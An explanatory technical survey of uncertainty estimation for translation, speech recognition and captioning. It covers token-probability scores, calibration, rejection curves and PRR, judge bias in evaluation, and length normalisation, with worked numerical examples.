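# Uncertainty Estimation for Translation, Speech Recognition and Image Captioning

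## Sequence outputs and the uncertainty methods built for classifiers

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning assesses how far a user can trust each output of a model, usually by attaching a number to the output. Such a number is useful in machine translation, speech recognition and image captioning, but it is harder to compute for them than for most tasks because the output is a sentence rather than a label from a short list. A translation system turns the German sentence "Das Schiff läuft um neun aus" into "The ship leaves at nine". A speech recogniser transcribes a recording of somebody saying that English sentence. An image captioner takes a photograph of a harbour and writes "A white ship leaves the harbour".

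The response to a bad score depends on the task. A translation agency would send the doubtful sentence to a human translator. A dictation program would flag a single doubtful word, such as a "ship" that might be "sheep", so it needs a score for every word as well as for the whole transcript. A website that describes pictures to blind readers might withhold the caption, since they cannot check it against the picture. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, add that a system could ask its user a clarifying question.

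Most methods for computing such scores come from work on classifiers, models that pick one label from a fixed list. Whether these methods also work for sentences depends on how a model produces a sentence.

### How a model writes a sentence

All three tasks are structured prediction problems. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (Vembu, 2009) characterizes these as problems in which the parts of the output depend on one another and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A program that chose each word of a translation separately would not account for how the words depend on one another.

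The common way to keep that dependence is to write from left to right. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and computes the probability of each token from the input and the tokens already on the page. If x is the input and y is an output of L tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

P(y | x) = ∏ P(y_l | y_<l, x), with l running from 1 to L,

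where y_l is the token at position l and y_<l stands for all the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the five words of "The ship leaves at nine" the probabilities 0.9, 0.95, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98. The sentence as a whole then has probability 0.38. Most of the loss comes from "leaves", where "sails" and "departs" were also good choices.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, built one framework for translation and speech recognition on this formula. They point out that at any single position the model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary and whose input includes the preceding words. Uncertainty methods for classifiers therefore apply to a single token, but difficulties arise when they are extended to a whole sentence.

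The formula describes a very common design for these tasks, but not a necessary one. *NLE* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that edits a draft transcript instead of writing token by token. Its average word error rate (roughly, the share of words it gets wrong) is 5.79%, against 5.82% for an autoregressive counterpart.

The formula assigns a probability to any sentence, but the system still needs a way to find a good one. Taking the most probable token at each step can produce a start with no good continuation, and there are too many possible sentences to try them all. Beam search is the usual compromise. At each step it extends a few partial outputs by every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. Malinin and Gales kept 5 partial outputs for translation and 20 for speech. Some newer translation systems no longer use beam search. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General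 Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a large language model writes a pool of candidate translations. Language models then judge the candidates in pairs, and a round-robin vote picks the winner. The winner may not be the most probable candidate, so probability is a less natural measure of trust.

During training, a model usually receives the correct previous tokens from a reference (a human-made translation, transcript or caption), regardless of what it would have generated. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training stable and fast. Researchers also use it to measure the probability a model assigns to a given reference. In actual use there is no reference, so the model receives the tokens it has already generated.

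### The classifier's toolkit

A classifier might label a photograph as a ship, a ferry or a barge. Its last layer produces a raw score for each label, say 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The simplest measure of confidence is the highest of these probabilities, 0.67. Entropy, −∑ p ln p, uses the whole distribution. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and ln 3, about 1.10, when the three labels share it equally. Here it is 0.83, fairly close to the maximum.

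Does 0.67 mean that the classifier is right two times out of three? That is the question of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the departure from this ideal they sort n predictions into groups B_m of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

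ECE = ∑ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a group and conf is the group's average confidence. If 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have confidence 0.6 and 60 of them are right, the ECE is half of 0.10 plus half of 0, or 5%. Most of the image and document classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested came out between 4% and 10%.

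Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the three probabilities above become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the labels does not change, so accuracy does not change either. One chooses the T that makes the correct labels of held-out data most probable. On a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The networks are old now, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) still used the method as the baseline for newer families of models. It also cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the inputs moved away from the training data, which limits how far one can rely on a correction fitted to familiar inputs.

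A score can be badly calibrated and still useful if it ranks the bad cases below the good ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set up two tests of this that became standard. Error detection tests whether the score separates a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. Out-of-domain detection tests whether it separates inputs unlike the training data from ordinary ones. The paper measured both by the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 50%. The highest softmax probability reached 93% at error detection on a set of small photographs in ten classes, even though it averaged 80% on the wrong predictions. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is badly misleading if taken literally,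 but a randomly chosen real digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

The last tool is the ensemble, several models trained for the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) was the first work to test neural network ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates, on classification and regression. Ensembles add information about how much the models disagree. For example, four classifiers might choose between the labels "ship" and "ferry". On a blurred photograph, all four may give each label a probability of 0.5. On a photograph of a vessel absent from their training data, two may put nearly all the probability on "ship" and the other two on "ferry". The average is 0.5 for each label in both cases, so only the disagreement between the models distinguishes them.

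The blurred photograph is a case of data uncertainty, which comes from the task itself and which more training data would not remove. The strange vessel is a case of knowledge uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could reduce. Total uncertainty combines the two. Much of the literature calls data uncertainty "aleatoric" and knowledge uncertainty "epistemic". *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from language: a request with several equally valid answers creates data uncertainty, and a model trained mostly on English has high knowledge uncertainty in a language with little training text. Baan and colleagues think this two-way split is too crude for language and propose a two-dimensional scheme instead. Most of the measurements on translation and speech,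 including ensemble formulas, still rely on the simpler split.

### Four assumptions that sentences break

Uncertainty methods built for classifiers assume that each input has one correct answer, that correctness has a clear test, that the set of possible outputs is small, and that no prediction feeds into a later one. All four assumptions fail for sentences, though how badly depends on the task.

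Uncertainty methods built for classifiers assume a single correct answer, which translation often lacks. "The ship sails at nine o'clock" and "The ship leaves at nine" are equally good translations of the same German sentence, and they compete for probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) makes the general point that the chance of a correct response is the chance of producing any one of a large set of responses with the same meaning. A model that gives one wording a probability of 0.38 might therefore be nearly certain of the meaning. Image captions vary at least as much, since two people rarely describe a photograph in the same words. Speech recognition is the exception. Malinin and Gales treat a recording as having only one correct transcript, and they consider translation the task with more data uncertainty.

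Speech recognition also comes closest to having a clear test of correctness. Word error rate (WER) adds up the wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript and divides by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "the ship leaves at nine" and the transcript is "the sheep leaves nine", one of the five reference words is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 40%. The rate can exceed 100%, as *Too Good to Be True* (2026) notes, when the extra words outnumber the correct ones. WER is the field's common measure, and *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare 86 systems on 12 datasets.

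Even so, it fits word-level confidence imperfectly, because a missing word, unlike a wrong or extra one, has no token and therefore no probability. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Google's Gemini had error rates of 2.1% for wrong words, 3.7% for extra words and 1.1% for missing words on quiet English recordings. Malinin and Gales labelled only wrong and extra words as errors, and call detecting missing words far more challenging.

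Translation has no such count. BLEU, the traditional measure, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference. "The vessel departs at 9 o'clock" shares no two-word run with "The ship leaves at nine", so it would score very low. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to predict human quality ratings from the source sentence, the translation and the reference. They tested both measures on pairs of translations that human raters had ranked. For English to German, their figures imply that BLEU scored the raters' preferred translation higher in about 62% of pairs, and the best version of COMET did so in about 71%. Chance would give 50%.

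Human judgement remains the standard for evaluating translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that re-rank their own candidates, and defers to the human evaluation that was to follow. WMT (2026), the yearly translation conference, ranks automatic quality scores by their correlation with human ratings. The choice of measure matters for uncertainty because ECE requires every output to be marked correct or incorrect. Malinin and Gales observe that if BLEU is used for this, a model's justified confidence in a good translation can be counted as a mistake because the translation shares few words with the reference.

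A vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L sequences of length L. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a sentence of 20 tokens, that is about 10^90 sequences. The ship classifier's entropy was a sum of three terms, all available after one pass through the network. The entropy of a translation model's output has one term for every possible sentence, and each sentence needs its own pass through the model. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) represents the possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token. The uncertainty along the path the model took is easy to compute, but the uncertainty of the whole process depends on every branch.

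In practice, methods therefore approximate uncertainty from either the few sentences kept by beam search or a random sample. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) states that drawing R samples takes R times the computation of generating one full output.

A large output space also makes the simplest confidence score, the probability of the whole output, less reliable. A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to shrink as the sentence gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and forty give 0.13, although the probability per token is the same. In *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*, Jagannatha and Yu (2020) conclude that this probability is often a poor estimate of confidence, and that calibration methods for classifiers do not extend to it directly. They had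 a language model label every word of a sentence with its part of speech and checked whether the complete labelling was right. The ECE was 35%, several times what Guo and colleagues had found for most classifiers. Platt scaling, the older method that temperature scaling is based on, reduced it only to 16%, while a method they designed for such outputs reduced it to 1.8%.

Finally, an autoregressive model's mistakes can affect its later predictions because it conditions each token on the ones it has already generated, whereas a classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Suppose a captioner starts with "A man" although the photograph shows only a ship. It may then give "in a red coat" a high probability because those words follow well from "A man". P(y_l | y_<l, x) is the probability of a token given the earlier ones, so it can be high for a token that merely elaborates a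 mistake. Testing with teacher forcing hides this problem because the model is fed correct previous tokens, while the captions it generates for users may contain earlier mistakes.

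## How an uncertainty score is tested when outputs are not simply right or wrong

To test an uncertainty score, a researcher needs both the score and a measure of quality for every output. A classifier's output is either right or wrong, so the researcher only has to check it against the correct label. For translations, transcripts and captions, the researcher has to choose a quality measure, and that choice can determine which uncertainty method appears best.

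### Ways of deciding that an output is wrong

Edit-distance alignment, the method behind word error rate (WER), is the most mechanical way to find the errors in an output. A program lines the output up with a reference so that as few words as possible count as wrong, missing or extra. This suits speech recognition, where the recording fixes the order of the words.

Aligning the output with a reference to find wrong words suits translation badly. Suppose the reference for "Das Schiff läuft um neun aus" is "The ship leaves at nine" and the system writes "At nine the ship leaves". The alignment with the fewest errors matches "the ship leaves" and counts "at nine" as two extra words at the beginning and two missing words at the end. That makes four errors against five reference words, a WER of 80%, although the translation is correct. An uncertainty score that correctly assigned low uncertainty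 to "nine" would be penalised. Malinin and Gales therefore tested the detection of single wrong words only on speech.

An automatic quality metric such as BLEU or COMET gives one number for the whole output. Many tests of uncertainty need each output labelled right or wrong, so researchers pick a cut-off. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, report that earlier work used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 for ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the reference. For speech translation, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) labels the lowest-scoring 5% of translations as hallucinations. The software used to compute the metric can also affect the label. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the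 Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that a widely used BLEU program returns zero whenever either the output or the reference has fewer than four words, so a correct one-word answer counts as wrong.

A researcher can also use a language model as a judge, giving it the input, the reference and the output and asking whether the output means the same as the reference. Such a judge would probably accept "At nine the ship leaves". But Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that its answer can change with the wording of the request and the choice of model, and even from one run to the next.

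The remaining option is human judgement, but people disagree too. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people mark the same answers to factual questions. Their agreement was 0.88 for one set of questions and 0.75 for a set of ambiguous ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human labels are also expensive, and only 6 of the 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text that Ilia and Aziz surveyed used them. The other 61 relied on an automatic measure, and only 14 of those checked it against human judgements.

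### The rejection curve

An uncertainty score can be tested without a cut-off between right and wrong outputs by setting aside the most doubtful outputs, as a user would. A rejection curve plots the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share set aside. If the score is informative, the curve rises faster than it would if outputs were rejected at random.

If four translations have qualities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a perfect score, or "oracle", would reject the 0.2 translation first. A real score might make one mistake and reject the 0.5 translation first, then the 0.2, then the 0.8. Random rejection leaves the expected average quality of the remaining translations at 0.6, however many are rejected.

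| Outputs rejected | Oracle | Real score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| Average of the column | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.600 |

Each row covers a quarter of the curve, so the average of a column is the area under its curve (AUC). The prediction rejection ratio is the share of the oracle's gain that the real score achieves:

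PRR = (AUC_score − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random) = 0.146 / 0.171 = 0.85.

*How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) uses this version, which drops the rejected outputs. A PRR below 0 means the score does worse than random rejection. Malinin and Gales instead replace each rejected output with its reference, as if a human translator had taken over, so quality rises even under random rejection. If a reference counts as quality 1, the same four translations and the same score give a PRR of 0.75, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

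Dividing by the oracle's gain matters because the largest possible gain differs between datasets. On the audiobook recordings that Malinin and Gales used, 55% to 75% of the transcripts had a WER of at most 10%. A few bad transcripts accounted for much of the error, so removing them reduced it greatly. The BLEU scores of their translations were spread across the whole range, so removing a few sentences brought little gain, even with the oracle's ranking.

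Malinin and Gales's best uncertainty scores still did better on speech recognition than on translation. The PRR was 66% and 72% on two sets of audiobook recordings, against 46% for translation from English to German and 39% from English to French. They attribute the gap to BLEU, which scores good translations low when their wording differs from the reference. Some of the gap may therefore come from a flaw in the test rather than in the uncertainty scores.

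### What AUROC and ECE measure instead

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detection percentages are values of AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC measures how well a score separates right outputs from wrong ones, which suits a dictation program that flags single words.

For the four translations, AUROC depends on the quality cut-off below which a translation counts as wrong. With a cut-off of 0.6, two translations are wrong, and the real score ranks both as more uncertain than the two right ones, so its AUROC is 1. With a cut-off of 0.4, only one translation is wrong, and the score ranks it as more uncertain than two of the three right ones, so its AUROC is 0.67. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) call the cut-offs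 in the literature quite arbitrary and prefer PRR for this reason.

ECE tests whether a user can take a stated confidence literally. Suppose the real score reports confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97 for the four translations. Its PRR is still 0.85, because PRR depends only on the order, but the confidences are far too high for translations with an average quality of 0.6. A constant score of 0.6 would match the average exactly but be useless for choosing which sentences to check. For outputs of graded quality, Vashurin and colleagues replace ECE with the mean squared difference between confidence and quality, which is 0.21 for the overconfident score and 0.075 for the constant one. A translation agency deciding which sentences to send to a human should still choose the overconfident score.

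Some researchers report the area under the rejection curve without the normalisation. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports it alongside AUROC as a measure of practical usefulness for language models that take audio as input. The area depends on both the model's accuracy and the uncertainty score, so the paper compares it with the accuracy before any rejection.

### Why PRR often stops at 50%

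Many papers compute PRR only over the first half of the rejection curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) justifies this by noting that few users would reject more than half of a system's outputs in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) gives another reason, which is that rejecting many outputs artificially inflates the quality of those that remain.

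The limit can change the result a great deal. In the example, the first half of the curve consists of the rows for 0 and 1 rejected outputs, and the PRR over those rows is 0.25, compared with 0.85 over the whole curve. The score made its only mistake at the first rejection, and the limit excludes the later rows that raised the PRR. Using only four outputs exaggerates the effect, but the limit always gives more weight to mistakes about the most doubtful outputs.

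Other papers use other ranges. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* uses 10% rejection for one speech dataset and 30% for another, roughly the share of hallucinated transcripts in each. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the full range. A PRR is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states its range and what happens to rejected outputs.

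### When the quality measure favours one method

PRR needs no cut-off, but it still depends on the quality measure, and every such measure makes errors. The harm from these errors depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score.

Unrelated errors are fairly harmless. If a measure gives the wrong label with probability p, regardless of the output, and right and wrong outputs are equally common, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

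AUROC_noisy = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.82 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the order of the two methods does not change.

Errors in the quality measure can reverse the ranking of uncertainty scores if they are related to one of the scores, and length is the best-documented cause. Suppose a system produces 100 short and 100 long translations, and 80 of each are good. An uncertainty score equal to the length contains no information about quality, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the quality measure wrongly marks half of the good long translations as bad. By this measure, 80 short and 40 long translations are good, while 20 short and 60 long ones are bad, and the score's measured AUROC rises to 0.71.

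Uncertainty scores often depend on the length of the output, as the probability of a whole sentence does. Santilli and colleagues studied how this affects evaluation in question answering, using 8 uncertainty methods, 7 quality measures, 4 models and 4 datasets. They found that ROUGE-L favoured short answers. They also tried using an answer's length alone as its uncertainty score. This performed comparably to actual uncertainty methods when quality was measured by shared words or by similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but ranked last when language models judged quality. The language-model judges also agreed with human labels better than the other measures did, on 450 answers each labelled by four people. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, provided that researchers first check them against people. They also warn against using the same model as the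 judge and as part of the uncertainty method, because its errors would then affect both the quality judgements and the uncertainty scores.

Evidence is mixed on whether a translation's length biases the metrics used to judge its quality. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that scores from COMET and two similar neural metrics barely changed with length, while the uncertainty scores changed clearly. *Penalizing Length* (2025) compared translations of equal true quality and found that metrics that work without a reference translation gave longer ones lower scores. Comparing translations of equal quality is the stricter test, because a flat trend across ordinary translations shows that a metric is unbiased only if true quality does not change with length either.

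In translation, the choice of quality metric changes which uncertainty methods perform best. In their 2024 benchmark, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues tested two open language models on up to 2,000 sentences each from French and German into English. With COMET as the quality metric, no method clearly won, since a method that compares several sampled translations did best for one model and simple scores based on token probabilities did best for the other. With AlignScore, a neural measure of whether two texts agree in content, methods that check whether sampled translations imply one another clearly did best.

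### Choosing a measure that flatters a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could raise an uncertainty score's ranking by choosing the quality measure. They compared 14 scores, two of which were just lengths, on question-answering datasets with several open models. They first measured quality by the average over many language-model judges and counted how often each score ranked in the top three. Then, leaving the scores unchanged, they chose the quality measure that favoured each one most. The share of cases in which the probability of the least likely token ranked in the top three rose from 12.5% to 50%. For perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token, the share rose from 12.5% to 44%, and for answer length it rose from 31% to 56%.

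Their main remedy is to use several judges, compute the AUROC under each and take the mean. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The cost was around $40 for all their experiments.

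They also recommend tasks in which a program can check the answer exactly, such as writing code that must pass tests, but translation and captioning have no such check. Another proposal is to damage the input by degrees, for instance by shuffling words, and see whether uncertainty rises with the damage. This is easier to apply to translation and captioning because it doesn't require judging the output. To combine many experiments, they use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, treating each experiment as a game between two methods, and they find that no method led on every kind of task.

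In one of their experiments, the model had to write text meeting set conditions, a task with many correct outputs, and most judges failed to reproduce the ranking from an exact check. The judges marked valid texts wrong when their meaning was completely different from the reference, unless the request explained that the reference was only an example. A judge of captions may face the same difficulty, since two good captions can describe different parts of a photograph.

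### Two kinds of judge error

A judge can mark a correct answer wrong (a false negative) or a wrong answer correct (a false positive). Ilia and Aziz show that the effect of either error depends on the confidence attached to the answer. If an uncertainty method gave a correct answer high confidence and the judge marks it wrong, the high confidence looks misplaced. If the method gave that answer low confidence, the same error makes the low confidence look justified. False positives have the opposite effects. Two judges that make the same number of errors can therefore differ in their effect on a method, with one making it look better than it is and the other making it look worse.

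To see how much this matters, they collected answers from four small language models to 300 factual questions and had people label 100 answers for each combination of model and question set. They ranked 7 uncertainty methods by AUROC, first using the human labels and then using automatic judges. They grouped the judges by F1, which measures agreement with the human labels on a scale from 0 to 1. Good judges scored above 0.7, medium ones between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad ones below 0.3.

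The best methods usually had the largest drops in AUROC when judges' labels replaced human ones. For one model, asking it to state its own confidence gave an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels. Labels from good judges lowered this by 0.11 on average and those from medium judges by 0.22, which took the method from first place to an average rank of 4.3. For another model, entropy had the lowest AUROC of the seven methods, 0.67. Labels from bad judges raised it by 0.29, and its average rank became 1.3.

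Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a method in first place can only fall and one in last place can only rise. Random errors by the judges also lower a good method's AUROC more than a useless one's, as the formula above implies. But random errors only pull AUROC towards 0.5, so where it rises from 0.67 to 0.96, the judges' errors must have been related to entropy.

Even judges with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 differed noticeably in how well they reproduced the human ranking of the uncertainty methods, so a high F1 did not guarantee a reliable ranking. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing a judge on the task where it will be used, by labelling a modest number of outputs by hand, ranking the methods with the human labels and with the judge's, and comparing the rankings. They found that relatively few labels were enough to tell judges apart, but they warn against adopting a judge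 from a paper on another task. The same check is useful when averaging over several judges, because averaging reduces the errors on which they differ but leaves any bias they share, such as a preference for short outputs.

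## From token probabilities to one score for a whole output

A translation model computes a probability for every token it generates, but a translation agency needs one score per sentence to decide which sentences to check. Every rule for combining token probabilities into that score depends on an assumption about where errors occur.

### Four ways to combine token probabilities

Write p_l for P(y_l | y_<l, x), the probability of the token at position l. The simplest rule multiplies these probabilities or, equivalently, adds up their logarithms:

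log P(y | x) = ∑ log p_l.

Summing the token log-probabilities assumes that an output is right only if every token is right, so each doubtful token counts in full. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, L, gives the length-normalised form, (1/L) ∑ log p_l. Raising e to this average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean. Averaging suits a translation that is slightly clumsy throughout, but it dilutes the effect of a single serious mistake.

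Mean token entropy, (1/L) ∑ H_l, averages the entropy H_l of the model's whole distribution at each position. It is based on the assumption that errors occur where many tokens were plausible, whichever one the model wrote. The minimum token probability, min p_l, is based on the assumption that whether the output is right depends on its least probable token.

Suppose output A has 5 tokens with probability 0.9 each, and output B has 20 tokens at 0.95 each. Output C has 19 tokens at 0.99 each and one wrong number, perhaps a departure time, at 0.2. To compute the entropies, also assume that five numbers had probability 0.2 each at that position, and that a single alternative had the remaining probability at every other position.

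| Output | Product | Geometric mean | Mean token entropy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The product ranks A first only because A is short; B's tokens are individually more certain. It ranks C last, but a correct output of 35 tokens, each with probability 0.95, would also score 0.17, so a low product does not reveal a mistake. The geometric mean ranks C above A, and mean token entropy ranks C as the most certain of the three. Only the minimum token probability reveals the wrong number in C.

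The minimum also raises false alarms. It would flag the correct translation "The ship leaves at nine" because "leaves" had a probability of only 0.5. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores and found that the plain sequence log-probability was among the top three in 37.5% of question-answering cases, three times as often as perplexity or the minimum. But most of the reference answers had only one or two words, so the result is weak evidence about full sentences.

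### How translation scores drift with length

Vashurin and colleagues measured how such scores change with length in translation. Three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B) translated eight test sets from Czech, Finnish, French, German, Lithuanian and Russian into English. For each of the 24 model and test set pairs, they fitted a straight line to the uncertainty score against output length, on normalised scales. They then corrected the scores for length and compared the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) before and after. The PRR columns below show averages over the eight test sets for Llama 3.1, with COMET as the quality metric.

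| Uncertainty score | Slope with length, all 24 cases | PRR before | PRR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sequence log-probability | 0.203 to 0.631 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Negative log-probability per token | −0.175 to −0.004 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.236 to −0.057 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Longer translations looked more uncertain by the sum. Dividing by length reversed this trend, so that they looked less uncertain by either average. This may be because tokens late in a sentence have more context to narrow them down.

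Translation quality changed much less with length. The slope of COMET was within 0.05 of zero in 18 of the 24 cases. Vashurin and colleagues write that most of the quality trends were not statistically significant, but 15 of the 24 COMET slopes in their results were significant. On one German test set, COMET fell with length for all three models, with slopes from −0.154 to −0.176. Uncertainty per token should have risen as the translations got worse, but it fell slightly.

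Their correction, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, needs no quality labels for translation. It fits a line û = αL + β to the uncertainty u of a set of outputs. The new score, u − û, compares each output's uncertainty with what is usual for its length. Suppose the fit for the negative sequence log-probability gives α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, so the line predicts 0.35 for 5 tokens and 1.10 for 20. The actual values for A, B and C are 0.53, 1.03 and 1.80, so their corrected scores are 0.18, −0.07 and 0.70. B is now the most certain output and C clearly the least.

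Averaged over all three models, the correction raised PRR under COMET by 0.09 for the sequence log-probability, 0.05 for the per-token version and 0.08 for mean token entropy. Corrected entropy was the best score, or tied for best, in 22 of the 24 cases. The gains vary with the quality metric and the language. Under MetricX, another neural metric, the sequence log-probability gained 0.18, but the per-token version gained only 0.02 and mean token entropy only 0.03. For Llama 3.1, the PRR of the sequence log-probability rose from 0.19 to 0.47 on Finnish but fell from 0.43 to 0.41 on one of the Russian sets.

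### When a long output really is more likely to be wrong

A translation's length depends mostly on the length of the source sentence, whereas the length of a solution to a mathematics problem depends on how hard the problem is and whether the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Removing the effect of length from a mathematics solution's score can therefore remove useful information.

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 competition problems, of which a Llama model with one billion parameters solved 26%. Length alone, with longer solutions counted as more doubtful, separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.76. The summed log-probability reached 0.79, but dividing it by the number of tokens lowered this to 0.55. The results were almost the same for a model with eight billion parameters, at 0.81 for the sum and 0.55 per token. On easier school problems,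 the smaller model's gap narrowed to 0.74 for the sum and 0.69 per token.

Dividing by length helped Self-Certainty, a confidence score that measures how far each token's distribution is from uniform. Its AUROC was 0.24 when summed over tokens and 0.71 when averaged. Every token adds a positive amount to the sum, so long solutions look confident even though they are more often wrong. Reversing the sum's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.76, the same as for length alone, which suggests that the sum measured little besides length.

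TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights, measures each token's uncertainty across the changed versions, and adds up the results. Its AUROC on the competition problems was 0.81. The paper's main comparison is between this sum and the average log-probability, which scored 0.55. The summed log-probability scored 0.79, almost as high as TokUR, without any changes to the weights.

Later work confirms that length is informative on such problems. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone gave an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 for eight models on the same kind of problems, whether or not the models had been specially trained in reasoning. But when the researchers fitted the length signal on one benchmark and applied it to another, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22, and no other signal they measured transferred as poorly.

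A length effect is real if longer outputs are wrong more often when checked by a method that length does not bias. The mathematics results meet this condition because a program compares each final answer with the known one. The effect is an artefact if the score changes with length while quality does not, as in most of the translation tests, or if length also biases the quality measure. Santilli and colleagues warn that other shared biases could distort a test in the same way and be harder to spot. For example, a language-model judge might favour a writing style that also goes with high stated confidence.

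Real differences in length and artefacts of scoring can occur in the same data. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong answer came with 1.33 to 4.79 times as much generated text as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then lengthened the reasoning without adding information, keeping the question and answer fixed. Two uncertainty scores moved in opposite directions, only because they combined the tokens differently.

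For tasks in which quality depends on length, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, q̂, to quality labels and use u − û − q̂, which restores the real trend of quality with length. On school mathematics, this raised the PRR of the per-token log-probability by 0.09 on average but did not improve that of the sequence log-probability, which already rose with length. Whether to divide by length also depends on what the score is for. Zhang and colleagues do divide by length when they choose among several solutions to one problem, where a longer solution no longer indicates a harder problem.

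Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that length normalisation was harmful in nearly all their settings, except for detecting inputs with shuffled words. They tested question answering, code and text written under set conditions, but not translation. Their question-answering figures also show an exception for semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers. It was among the top three scores in 56% of cases with normalisation and in 12.5% without it.

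### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

A wrong number can ruin a translation, but an unusual choice between "at" and "by" may not matter. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) therefore weights each token's uncertainty by its relevance to the meaning. The method removes each token in turn, uses a separate model to measure how much the text's meaning changes, and scales the weights to add up to 1. If the wrong number in output C had a weight of 0.5 and the other 19 tokens shared the rest, weighting would lower C's geometric mean from 0.91 to 0.44. A and B would stay at 0.90 and 0.95, so C would rank last.

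Other methods take the weights from the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) uses them to weight the log-probabilities. Attention settings chosen on one question-answering dataset also improved AUROC on two others, although the paper notes that it is sometimes hard to see why a token received a high or low weight. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses attention to select which tokens to include. It has to correct for high attention weights on the nearest tokens and, in some models, on the marker that opens the text, because these weights have little to do with meaning.

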